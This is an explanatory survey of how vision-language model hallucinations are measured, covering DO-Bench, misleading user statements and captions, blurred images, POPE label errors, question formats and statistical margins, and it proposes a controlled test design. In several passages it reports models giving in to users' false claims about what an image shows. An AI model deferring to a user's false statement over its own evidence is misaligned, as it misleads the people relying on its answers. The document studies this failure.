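In the small images the outlines disappear, and neither people nor models could read the outlined text. The models read the shaded text in these images almost perfectly, so the shaded letters aren't too hard for them. The sharp outlines seem to prevent them from reading the shading at the larger size. İncidelen and colleagues didn't test the shaded text alone at that size, which would have confirmed this. They also used only one style of lettering.

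Claude Sonnet 5 usually reported only the outlined text and missed the shaded one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reported a second text for nearly every image but never got it entirely right. Models sometimes identified a few of the shaded letters and filled in the rest, but most of the second texts were unrelated to the real ones. When simply asked to transcribe all the text, Flash-Lite reported an average of only 1.09 texts per image. With the longer prompt, which stated that there was a second text, it usually supplied one, much as models describe an object that a question presupposes.

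### Reading the expected word

Text in an image can override what a model sees, and models can also misread the text itself when they expect something different. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) changed a "MOTEL" sign to "MMOTEL". Models still answered "MOTEL", and they also ignored an extra letter on a "PULL" sign. These are visual hallucinations about text rather than objects, but they resemble the errors with five-legged animals, where models gave the usual number of legs.

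A wider test used 1,730 examples, with many isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare words. People achieved an F1 score of 96.8, compared with 48.3 for a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, 45.3 for GPT-4o and 43.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Expectations can't account for the whole gap, because the set also favours text that is partly hidden, faint or in an unusual font. The edited signs are better evidence that expectations affect how models read text, since only a letter changes, but they are single examples.

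Liu and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside the models. For each layer, they compared the probability of the wrong word with that of the right one:

- tendency to misread = probability of the wrong word / (probability of the wrong word + probability of the right word)

Layers with more attention on the part of the image containing the text tended to have lower scores. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened by mixing the output of the layer with the most attention on the text into that of the final layer, in a ratio of one to nine. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score from 48.3 to 53.8 and that of Mini-Monkey, another small model, from 46.5 to 50.6. LLaVA-NeXT improved by only 0.6 points, which the researchers attribute to its limited ability to read text. Prompting Mini-Monkey to look at the text before answering raised its score by just 0.3 points.

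## Can a test tell a failure to see from a failure to resist text?

Suppose a photo shows a kitchen with a saxophone on the counter. A user writes "I am certain there is no saxophone in the image" and asks a vision-language model whether there is one. If the model says no, it may have failed to see the saxophone, or it may have seen it and deferred to the user. That answer alone can't show which. It would help to test whether the model finds the saxophone without the user's statement, and whether it finds it in a photo cropped to the counter.

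*DO-Bench*, a benchmark from April 2026, consists of such comparisons. In a pilot study with two models from 2023, the researchers found that cropping corrected many false negatives, while more confident statements overturned many correct answers. They built the benchmark to measure the two effects separately.

### Ten questions about each scene

An image generator produced 124 indoor and outdoor scenes, each with one object that doesn't usually belong there, like the saxophone. The generator also erased an object that people would expect in the scene, such as a kettle. Li and colleagues used the same two kinds of object in ORIC, but *DO-Bench* adds the user's statements and the closer views. Each scene has ten questions:

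| Object | View | User's statement | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxophone (present) | Full scene | None, "I suspect", "I believe", "I am certain" | False negative |
| Saxophone (present) | Saxophone and its neighbours; saxophone only | None | False negative |
| Kettle (absent) | Full scene | None, "I suspect", "I believe", "I am certain" | False positive |

The example statements in the main text all deny that the object is present, as in "I suspect there is no object in the image". Such a statement is misleading about the saxophone but would be true of the kettle, so a model that trusted the user would answer correctly about the kettle.

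The results suggest that the statements about absent objects, such as the kettle, falsely claim that they are present. InstructBLIP-7B, a model from 2023, has a recall of 43% over all six questions about present objects and 89% in the two closer views, so its recall in the full scene is only 20%. Its precision and yes rate imply that it reported 93% of the absent objects. A model that misses most present objects and reports nearly all absent ones is probably following false statements in both cases.

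### The two scores

PerceptionAbility measures how often a model finds the present object in the two closer views:

- PerceptionAbility = 100 − average false-negative rate in the two closer views, in per cent

GPT-5.2 missed an average of 12.5% of the objects in these views, so it scores 87.5.

PriorRobust measures how well a model's answers hold up against the user's statements. It uses the error rates in the full scene at the four levels, from no statement (e₀) to "I am certain" (e₃). Plotted against the level, the error rates form a curve, and the score depends on the area under it:

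- area = (e₀/2 + e₁ + e₂ + e₃/2) / 3
- PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − average of the areas for false negatives and false positives)

Dividing by 3 makes the area 1 for a model that is always wrong. Suppose a model's false-negative rates are 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and its false-positive rates are 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The false-negative area is (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.30) / 3, or 0.317. The false-positive area is (0.025 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 3, or 0.125. Their average is 0.221, so PriorRobust is about 77.9.

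The table gives some of the results. The last two columns are percentages calculated from the published precision, recall and yes rates, and they cover all views and statement levels.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 | 56.9 | 93.3 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 89.1 | 36.7 | 55.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 | 39.9 | 3.2 |
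| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 | 19.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 | 18.0 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 | 7.5 | 19.4 |

InstructBLIP-7B has a slightly higher PerceptionAbility than GPT-5.2 but a far lower PriorRobust. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the two models see about equally well, but the older InstructBLIP-7B goes along with the user's misleading text more often. The commercial models were recent when the benchmark appeared, but their makers have since released newer ones.

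PriorRobust also doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's errors are almost all false negatives. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest score in the table, but its false-positive rate is almost five times GPT-5.2's.

### What the scores mix together

A model that always says yes scores 100 on PerceptionAbility, because the questions about the two closer views never ask about an absent object. InstructBLIP-7B's score of 89.1 may therefore reflect a tendency to say yes more than good vision. The same may be true of InternVL2.5-2B, which said that about half of the absent objects were present.

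Cropping both enlarges the saxophone and removes its unlikely setting, so we can't tell which change helped a model find it. The middle view, which keeps the neighbouring objects, only partly solves this.

PriorRobust has a different problem, because it counts errors that a model would have made without any statement. A model that fails only to resist text, making no mistakes until the user is certain and then always giving in, would have two areas of 0.167 and score 83.3. A model that fails only to see, ignoring the user but getting one question in six wrong at every level, would also score 83.3. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 have scores close to this, so we can't tell from the score alone which of the two they resemble. The researchers' charts of error rates at each level are more informative.

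InstructBLIP-7B's low score has a similar explanation. The model seems to follow the user, but it was already close to guessing without a statement. Its error rates imply that it missed at least 46% of the full-scene questions that had no statement, even if it missed every one that did.

One remedy is to start with questions that a model gets right. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) focuses on such questions, then adds text that contradicts the image. The performance of 11 models fell by an average of 48.2% after one round of persuasion. A model can still get the first answer right by luck, but this method comes closer to measuring the effect of the text.

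If the statements about absent objects do assert their presence, every statement in *DO-Bench* is false. A model could then score well by contradicting the user every time. The scene and the user also always suggest the same wrong answer, as in Khayatan and colleagues' presupposition questions.

### How far to trust the numbers

With 124 scenes, a 12.5% miss rate in one view has a margin of error of about 6 points. The 1.2-point difference in PerceptionAbility between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence that one perceives better than the other. The researchers ran the commercial models three times, which averages out some randomness in the answers but doesn't add scenes.

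The right answer to six of the ten questions is yes, so a model that always answers yes would be 60% accurate. Seven of the 14 open models were less accurate than that. Always answering yes would also give an F1 score of 75, higher than any of the open models scored.

The published results don't seem to cover the same mix of questions for every model. Precision times yes rate, divided by recall, gives the share of questions about present objects. That share should be 60%, and it is for most of the open models, but it is two thirds for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and all three commercial models. Leaving one of the four absent-object conditions out of their totals would produce this difference. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's error rates also give a PriorRobust of at least 64 under the published formula, not the reported 61.6.

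The researchers checked several other possible problems:

- **Crop size.** Wider margins around the object usually changed PerceptionAbility by no more than a few points, although Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 83.9 to 77.0.
- **Version of PriorRobust.** Three versions ranked nine open models similarly, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score varied between 61.6 and 73.1. The text describes the versions as different sets of statements, while the table's caption calls them different ways to calculate the area.
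- **Traces of editing.** Models didn't report erased objects significantly more often in images with stronger visible traces. This doesn't rule out subtler clues, such as an empty space where a kettle would normally stand.
- **Real photos.** A set of 50 photos, with ten questions each, showed the same general trends. The researchers still had to edit these photos to erase the expected objects.

Five annotators also inspected every image and statement, but the main results come from generated scenes, which may be easier or harder for a model than ordinary photos.

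The table of results doesn't support the paper's claim that larger models are often better at finding an object in a closer view. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, PerceptionAbility falls from 89.1 at 3 billion parameters to 81.1 at 72 billion. In the InternVL2.5 family, it is 89.1 for the smallest model and 87.9 for the largest.

### Does misleading text do more harm when an object is hard to see?

To see how the two effects combine, the researchers tested every statement level with every view on four sizes of InternVL2.5, from 2 to 38 billion parameters. They tested only objects that were present, so the results cover only false negatives. Narrowing the view reduced the number of missed objects at every statement level, and a more confident user increased it in every view.

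For most of the models, the curves for the three views ran roughly parallel. The researchers conclude that the two effects are "approximately separable", meaning that a statement adds about the same number of errors in any view. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model, which missed nearly everything with "I am certain", so the closer views could hardly help.

Four closely related models can't establish this for models in general. Whether two effects look independent also depends on whether errors are measured as rates or odds. Suppose a false statement raises the false-negative rate from 20% to 50% in the full scene and from 5% to 35% in the crop. Both rates rise by 30 points, so the curves are parallel. But the odds of an error rise fourfold in the full scene and about tenfold in the crop. If the statement had multiplied the odds by four in both views, the rate in the crop would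 have risen only to about 17%, and the curves wouldn't have been parallel.

*When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) provides a real example, using a misleading scene instead of a misleading statement. GPT-5.2 read text in 781 images, with the text either clear or moderately blurred. Some misreadings seem to come from the surrounding scene, and blur raised their rate from 29.6% to 45.3% with the scene visible and from 11.0% to 20.9% with it greyed out. Measured in percentage points, blur had a larger effect with the scene visible (15.7 against 9.9), but it roughly doubled the odds of such an error in both cases.

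Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested independence on the scale of log-odds, where multiplying the odds becomes addition. They gave four open models an image and a passage that supported different answers. They blurred the image to six degrees and replaced between none and all of the passage's words, which made 36 combinations. For each question, they also measured which answer the model favoured with only the image, only the passage and neither. They then predicted its preference with both:

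- log-odds of the passage's answer = starting preference + text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence

Suppose a model has no starting preference, and the evidence is 3 from the passage and −2 from the image. With both weights at 1, the total is 1 and the model follows the passage. If the text weight drops to 0.6, the total is −0.2 and the model narrowly follows the image. If blur then weakens the image evidence to −0.5, the total becomes 1.3 and the model follows the passage again, even though it gives the image more weight than the text.

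Barua and colleagues fitted the weights using only combinations with at most one degraded source, then predicted the other 25. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in preferences for three models and 69% for Gemma 3. Letting the effect of one source depend on the other improved the predictions by at most 0.1 percentage points. The undamaged passages provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the clear images, probably because a passage states its answer outright. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the image more weight throughout, yet Qwen3.5-4B still leaned towards the passage on one set of photos. A model can therefore follow misleading text without a general bias towards text.

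This supports the idea that the effects are separable better than the parallel curves do. But the tested models are small, and the questions had no correct answer, so the results don't show how often a model would give a false positive or a false negative.

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, found a strong interaction with a different kind of text. Their four open models got a photo with a correct caption, either alone or mixed with 20 near-copies that gave a wrong answer. The combined loss from heavy blur and false captions exceeded the sum of the separate losses by 17 to 43 points. InternVL3-8B had the largest gap:

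| Accuracy (%) | Correct caption only | With 20 false captions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photo | 93 | 49 |
| Heavily blurred photo | 97 | about 10 |

The last figure follows from the others and the reported gap. Blurring the photo does no harm when the only caption contains the answer, and a clear photo can help the model choose among conflicting captions. When the photo is blurred and the captions conflict, the model can do little better than pick one of the 21 captions at random, which would be right about 5% of the time.

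The interaction remains when measured in odds. The false captions divided the odds of a correct answer by about 13 with the clear photo and by roughly 300 with the blurred one. Averaging over easy and hard questions can distort these factors, but the result still gives reason not to assume that misleading text and poor visibility always act independently.

The effect of making a source harder to read also depends on the kind of question. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) gave six open models conflicting images and texts and degraded one of the two. On arithmetic problems, degrading the text changed the preferences of five models more than degrading the image did. On questions about charts, degrading the image had the larger effect on all six, and also on GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

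### Diagnosing a single answer

*DO-Bench* gives each model two average scores, but the same model can fail to see one object and give in to the user about another. Basavaraj and Chandel diagnose individual answers by measuring how strongly the image alone and the document alone influence the model. Suppose a photo shows a cat and a document says it is a dog. If the model hardly favours "cat" when given only the photo, the problem is perception, and following the document is reasonable. If the model favours "cat" from the photo more strongly than it favours "dog" from the document, but answers "dog" when given both, it has combined the evidence badly.

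They also reversed each conflict, pairing a photo of a dog with a document about a cat. If a model answers "dog" both times, it may prefer that answer whichever source supports it. Models gave the same answer both times for 28% to 41% of the pairs, depending on the model. A test with only the first version would count these cases as following the text. *DO-Bench* has no such reversal, so its results can't distinguish a model that trusts a user's claim that there is a kettle from one that tends to say there is a kettle anyway.

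Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced the image with a black one to find out where a model's use of images fails. They gave nine open models 1,000 questions each, about a third of them about whether an object was present. They first checked whether the black image made statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable, then whether it changed the probabilities of the words in the answer, and finally whether the model refused to answer:

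| Response to a black image | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Doesn't register that the image is missing | 5.6% |
| Registers it, but the word probabilities hardly change | 18.6% |
| Registers it and the probabilities change, but the model invents an answer | 28.1% |
| Refuses or says that the image is blank | 47.8% |

The two Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B invented an answer in 72%. The middle categories depend on Hong and Quan's threshold for a change in probabilities, and other reasonable thresholds put the share of invented answers between 14.7% and 35.8%. Noticing that an entire photo is missing is also much easier than noticing a saxophone in a cluttered kitchen, so the method can show that a model ignores images but not that it can detect small objects.

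The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can make the other worse. As a safeguard against misleading text, Basavaraj and Chandel asked each question with and without the document and kept the image-only answer if the two answers differed. This raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 32% to 75% when the documents were false, but lowered it from 95% to 47% when the documents were correct and the photos were heavily blurred.

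## How can an evaluation control these conditions?

Ideally, an evaluation changes one condition and keeps everything else the same, but changing one condition tends to change other things too. Adding images makes the prompt longer, a harder object is often a different object, and a misleading question may need a different kind of answer. The design below combines every level of each of the four conditions with every level of the others, so it can also show whether two conditions together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest.

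### A kettle and a hairdryer

Suppose a researcher photographs a kitchen and a bathroom with her camera on a tripod. In each room she takes one photo with a kettle on the counter, one with a hairdryer in the same place and one with neither. The kettle is expected in the kitchen and the hairdryer in the bathroom. Each object appears in both rooms, so a difference in a model's results between expected and unexpected objects can't arise just because kettles are easier to recognize. A shampoo bottle would be a worse choice than a hairdryer, because kitchens contain many similar bottles.

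To make the objects harder to see, she shrinks a copy of each photo to a quarter of its width and enlarges it again. This blurs the photo without changing its size, so the number of visual tokens stays the same. She could instead take a second photo from further away, but that would show more of the room, and the extra furniture might suggest a kettle. However, blurring can also make the room itself harder to recognize.

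The model receives each photo alone, among seven plain grey images, and among seven photos of other places that contain neither object. Each time, it answers a question such as "Does image 3 show a kettle?", where the number is the photo's position. One of three sentences precedes the question: "The owner says that image 3 shows a kettle", "The owner says that image 3 shows no kettle" or "The owner says that image 3 is from Tuesday".

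Two rooms, two objects, presence or absence, and two levels of sharpness make 16 combinations. Using each combination with three sets of images and three sentences gives 144 prompts per pair of rooms. With 150 pairs, each model answers 21,600 prompts. If that is too many, dropping a level of some condition is better than using fewer pairs of rooms, because the number of pairs limits the precision of every comparison.

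| Condition | What varies | What else could change | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | One image or eight | Input length, position of the relevant photo, number of answer options | Grey images of the same size, every position used equally often, a yes/no question about one image |
| Visibility | Sharp or blurred photo | Framing, number of visual tokens, kind of object | Same photo at the same size, with and without the object |
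| Scene | Object fits the room or doesn't | Object, its size, look-alikes, editing marks | Both objects in both rooms, no editing |
| Text | Claim of presence, claim of absence, irrelevant remark | Length, question format, whether the claim is true | Similar sentences before the same question, each claim true half the time |

The grey images help separate the effect of adding images from the effect of their content. If accuracy already falls with grey images, the content of the distractors can't be the cause. If it falls only with photos, their content probably matters. Because grey images are unusual, part of the test is worth repeating with unrelated photos, as Cho and colleagues did. With an open model, the researcher can also pool visual tokens to shorten the input without removing an image, as in *More Images, More Problems?*.

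Asking about one numbered image prevents errors from accumulating over the set, but it doesn't test whether the model can combine information across images. The researcher needs a separate question for that, such as how many of the photos show a kettle. Adding up the model's answers about each photo alone would give the total to expect if it made no further mistakes when combining them.

The claims about the kettle are true for half the photos and false for the rest, so a model gains no advantage by always trusting the owner or always contradicting him. The question also stays the same, whereas in the test by Khayatan and colleagues, adding the presupposition changed a yes/no question into an open-ended one.

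Some scenes are hard to stage, such as a street without cars, so the researcher has to edit a photo instead. An edit can leave a smudge that reveals where the object was. She can make a similar edit in the photo that keeps the object, such as by erasing a cup of about the same size, so that both versions contain traces. She can also remove objects in two different ways. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) both greyed out distracting objects and painted over them with plausible background. If both kinds of edit change the answers in the same way, marks left by only one of them are less likely to be the cause.

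### Did each change do what it should?

A model may do equally well on sharp and blurred photos because it handles blur well, or because the blur was too weak to matter. The researcher needs to find out which is true without relying on the scores she wants to explain.

People can check visibility by looking for the kettle in both versions of the photo at the size the model receives. They should find it almost every time in the sharp version and less easily in the blurred one. If they can't find it at all, no model could be expected to answer correctly, and the photo belongs in a separate test of whether models answer that they can't tell.

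To measure how strongly the scene suggests an object, other people can look at the empty counter and rate how likely a kettle or a hairdryer would be there. They should also rate the blurred photos. If they no longer recognize the bathroom, the blur has weakened the misleading scene along with the view of the object.

*DO-Bench* has such a check for its statements of growing certainty. The researchers used a language model to measure how strongly each statement contradicted the claim that the object was there. They kept only cases in which the contradiction grew stronger from level to level, and also had people judge the order. This confirms that the statements differ in strength, but not that the tested models respond to them. To check that, a researcher can replace the photo with a grey image and give only the owner's claim. If a model ignores the claim even then, it isn't necessarily relying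 on the photo when it ignores the claim with the photo present.

To test the effect of more images, the researcher can ask the model to name the place shown in each of the eight photos, which would reveal whether it has mixed up their numbers. The researcher should also compare the token counts for one image and for eight, in case the system shrinks images when there are more of them.

### When the labels are wrong

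Staged photos have reliable labels because the researcher put the kettle there herself. Most evaluations take photos from existing collections, along with the mistakes in their labels. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, measured the consequences for POPE, the 2023 yes/no test based on MSCOCO. Two people looked at all 500 of its photos again and agreed on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous:

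| POPE's label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Absent, chosen at random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Absent, common in the collection | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Absent, often seen with the objects in the photo | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Many of the wrong "present" labels were for look-alikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "absent" labels were mostly for things that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass. Ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

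Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models again. The ranking by F1, averaged over POPE's three versions, changed a great deal:

| Model | Yes rate on POPE | Rank on POPE | Rank with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 4 | 12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 7 | 16 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 | 1 |
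| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 | 4 |

The models that fell in the ranking had said yes more often than those that rose. When an absent object is labeled "present", a wrong yes is scored as correct and a correct no as a false negative. InternVL2.5-78B seemed to miss 16.9% of the present objects with the old labels, but only 6.6% with the new ones.

The ranking exaggerates the differences between models, because only 1.4 points of F1 on POPE separated first place from twelfth. The two larger InternVL models in the table are about equally good at telling present objects from absent ones, with a d' of 2.6 (26B) and 2.7 (78B) under the old labels, and 3.4 and 3.3 under the new ones. They changed places mainly because one answers yes more readily than the other, and the wrong labels had favoured that.

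Correcting labels can also reveal errors. In the random version of POPE, the number of false positives nearly doubled for most models after the correction, and it rose from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B. The labels on about 140 questions had changed from present to absent, and models had said yes to some of these questions, possibly because of the look-alikes.

Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) tested a method that sometimes answers after a single look at an image. On POPE, 234 of those answers were marked wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were real errors.

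### Why plausible objects attract wrong labels

A search for hard negatives looks for photos that seem to contain an object but have no label for it. Photos in which someone forgot to label the object fit that description perfectly. Suppose a collection has 100,000 pairs of a photo and an object labelled absent, and the object is in fact present in 1,000 of them. A filter keeps the pairs in which the object looks most likely. It keeps half of the wrongly labelled pairs and 2% of the others:

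- wrong labels kept: 0.5 × 1,000 = 500
- correct labels kept: 0.02 × 99,000 = 1,980
- share of wrong labels: 500 / 2,480 ≈ 20%

Only 1% of the labels were wrong before filtering. A model with perfect vision would therefore appear to have a false-positive rate of 1% on the whole collection and 20% on the hard negatives. Someone who trusted the labels would wrongly attribute the 19-point difference to contextual bias.

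POPE's adversarial questions have far fewer wrong labels than this. One reason may be that POPE chooses absent objects by counting which labels appear together, without looking at the photo. Min and colleagues instead used CLIP to compare the photo itself with the object's name. Such a filter responds directly to objects that are in the photo but missing from its labels, so the examples it selects could include a higher share of wrong labels.

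Filtering makes the problem easier to fix, since people need to check only 2,480 pairs instead of 100,000. At least two people should judge each pair without seeing any model's answer, and they should be able to mark it as ambiguous. People often check only the questions that a model got wrong, but this can only raise the model's score, because wrong answers that were marked correct are never checked.

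Human judgement is not perfect either. Two reviewers sorted 1,000 of Cho and colleagues' questions into categories such as "needs several images" or "ambiguous", and they agreed on 82.3% of them. Judging whether a kettle is present should be easier, but it would still help to publish how often the reviewers agreed.

Using a vision-language model as the reviewer is cheaper, but it is circular if the same model is also being tested, as Qwen2-VL-7B was in the work by Khayatan and colleagues. If a better model correctly reports a kettle that the reviewer missed, its answer is counted as a false positive. Khayatan and colleagues suggest checking labels with several models. That helps when the models make different mistakes, but similar training data may lead them to make the same ones. It is safer to use models from families that aren't in the test and have people check the hardest cases.

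Generating images avoids some of this work. *Tone Matters* (2026) uses images designed to lack whatever the prompt asks for, so any answer that describes it is a hallucination. But a test in which the requested content is always absent can measure only false positives.

### Yes or no, several options, or a description

The format of a question affects the result even when the image stays the same. *Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) took questions about everyday photos that a model had answered correctly in its own words, and used a language model to rewrite them as yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each got more than 15% of these questions wrong in at least one of the new formats. The format doesn't explain all of these errors, because some of the original answers may have been lucky guesses and two new questions give a model two chances to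 fail.

The models also directed less attention to the relevant object when they had to choose an answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the object's share of attention was 19% for open-ended questions, 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. Fan and colleagues conclude that this shift in attention is the main cause of the errors.

Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, found a different problem, which is that models can describe two objects correctly but compare them wrongly. They asked eight open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether two things in a photo had the same colour or material. InternVL3 answered "no" when asked whether a frisbee and a dress had different colours, but when asked about each separately, it described the frisbee as white and the dress as red. Across all eight models, comparing the separate descriptions gave the right answer to 66.3% of the questions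 the models had got wrong.

Most models were biased toward one answer. Qwen3.5-9B was right about 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that matched. InternVL3.5-8B had the opposite bias and was right about 51.8% of the pairs that differed and 76.2% of those that matched. These biases were hard to see in overall accuracy because 502 of the 670 pairs differed. A program that always answered "different" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than the average model.

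Reversing the wording of a question exposes such a preference. If a model answers yes to both "Are they the same colour?" and "Are they different colours?", at least one answer is wrong whatever the photo shows. The models gave contradictory answers to 31.4% of the questions on average, or about 23% when the oldest model, LLaVA-1.5, is excluded. LLaVA-1.5 did so on 91.6%. Swapping the order of the two answer options also changed some answers, 11.8% on average for the six models tested, though the share varied by model.

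To give the models a better view, Wu and Latecki cropped and enlarged both objects and placed them side by side, but average accuracy rose only from 68.2% to 69.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that too little attention to the object causes most errors, although the two groups of researchers used different questions. A crop can also fail to correct an error even when it shows the object clearly.

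Their remedy is to have the model describe each thing separately, then decide from the two descriptions without the image. On a larger set of 957 comparison questions, this raised average accuracy from 72.4% to 83.2%. Accuracy rose for both matching and differing pairs, so the models weren't just saying "different" more often. Given their own descriptions, seven of the models scored 79.9% with the photo also in the prompt, 86.3% with a grey image and 88.1% with no image. The grey-image result shows that the photo's content interfered with the decision, beyond any effect of having an image in the prompt.

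These comparisons concern colours and materials, and the method doesn't transfer directly to questions about presence, because asking a model to describe the kettle suggests that there is one. Instead, the researcher can ask what is on the counter, without mentioning a kettle, and compare the response with the model's yes-or-no answer about the kettle. She can also ask half the time whether the kettle is missing from the photo, so that yes is the correct answer when it is absent.

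With multiple-choice questions, the chance of a lucky guess depends on the number of options, and one wrong choice can combine both kinds of error. Models may also favour certain letters, so Cho and colleagues made each letter the correct answer about equally often. Yes/no questions are therefore better for the main comparison, with the other formats used as a check on a smaller set.

Free descriptions avoid putting the object's name in the prompt, but they don't reliably reveal false negatives. The length of a description also matters. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025), three models from 2023 described 500 everyday photos. Hallucinated objects tended to appear late in the descriptions, which could mean that errors build up as the text gets longer.

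Zheng and colleagues argue that a model starts inventing objects when it runs out of ones it can recognize but still tries to give a complete answer. To test this, they cropped the photos to about a third of their area, or gave the model two sentences about the photo and asked for other details. In both cases, hallucinated objects appeared earlier. This fits their explanation, but they measured each object's position relative to the length of the text. Invented objects could appear earlier because the real ones that normally come first are gone, even if the model invented the same number as before.

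A length limit alone doesn't make descriptions comparable. A model that can write a hundred words about a crowded kitchen without inventing anything might have to invent objects to write as much about an empty corridor. Researchers should therefore compare photos with similar numbers of visible objects, and report both how many objects each description names and how many of them are wrong. The errors are fairly stable across prompts. When the models described each photo in response to five different prompts, only about 30% of the hallucinated mentions named an object that appeared in just one of the five descriptions.

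The program that reads the answers can also change the results. Cho and colleagues scored the same answers from 21 models with their own program and with the official programs of eight benchmarks. Accuracy on a benchmark changed by up to 17.5 points, and as many as 25 of the 210 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of answers by hand, including some that the program couldn't read.

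### Letting the model say that it can't tell

Users would often prefer "I can't tell" to a guess. If researchers count such answers as errors, a model scores higher by guessing, but if they exclude these answers, a model can raise its score by answering only the easy questions. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 48 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 90 right. The first is 96% accurate on the questions it answered, but it gave 42 fewer correct answers than the second.

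An evaluation should report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for present and absent objects. The researcher can then repeat the questions the model abstained on, each in a new conversation, and require a yes or no. If these forced answers are no better than chance, the model was right to abstain.

Models sometimes abstain too often. Wu and Latecki let models answer "cannot tell" when describing an object, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 46% of the objects. Its accuracy on the comparison questions rose from 84.5% to 89.0% when it used InternVL2.5's descriptions instead of its own, so many of those objects must have been clear enough to describe. The option to abstain should be tested in a separate run, because offering it may change when a model answers yes or no.

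### How many scenes are enough?

*DO-Bench* has 124 scenes. If a model errs in half of them, the standard error of that rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 124), or 4.5 percentage points. The margin of error is about twice that, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 59%. Asking ten questions about each scene gives 1,240 answers, but they aren't independent, because a confusing reflection may cause errors on all ten questions about a scene. Treating them as independent would shrink the standard error to a misleading 1.4 points.

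Comparing the same scenes under two conditions is more precise than comparing different scenes. Suppose a model looks for a kettle in 150 kitchens:

- It misses the kettle in both the sharp and the blurred photo of 22 kitchens.
- It misses it only in the blurred photo of 20.
- It misses it only in the sharp photo of 8.

Its miss rate rises from 20% to 28%. With b and c for the two kinds of kitchen where the answers differ, and n for all kitchens:

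- standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so the 8-point increase has a margin of error of about 7 points and is probably real. If the sharp and blurred photos came from different kitchens, the standard error would be 4.9 points and the margin of error almost 10, so the same increase could easily be chance.

For more complicated measures, such as d' or the combined effect of blur and text, the researcher can resample the 150 pairs of rooms. A program draws 150 pairs at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all 144 answers for each. It calculates the measure, then repeats the draw and calculation several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results give a margin of error that accounts for answers about the same pair being related.

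This margin applies only to the models tested. To generalize to other models, the researcher also has to resample the models, as Cho and colleagues did for their grey-image test with 23 models. Even resampling can overstate the certainty if many of the models belong to the same few families.

The kettle design has 72 combinations of conditions, so some will differ by chance. The researcher should decide in advance which comparisons matter most. Wu and Latecki fixed their prompts and rules and wrote down four predictions before running their main test. All four were correct, which is stronger evidence than four patterns found afterwards.

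### Errors that cancel out

Each combination of conditions needs its own false-negative and false-positive rates. The following invented results show what accuracy alone would hide:

| Photo and sentence | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, "from Tuesday" | 15% | 10% | 87.5% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| Sharp, "shows a kettle" | 5% | 26% | 84.5% | 2.3 | −0.50 |
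| Blurred, "from Tuesday" | 45% | 5% | 75.0% | 1.8 | 0.76 |

The owner's claim makes the model report an absent kettle more than twice as often, but it also makes the model miss fewer kettles. The two changes nearly cancel out, so accuracy falls by only three points and the model looks more robust to misleading text than it is. Since d' stays the same, the text has changed only how readily the model says yes.

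Blurring the photos halves the false positive rate but triples the miss rate, because the model becomes less likely to answer yes whether or not the object is present. A test with only absent objects would not detect the misses, so the model would wrongly appear more reliable.

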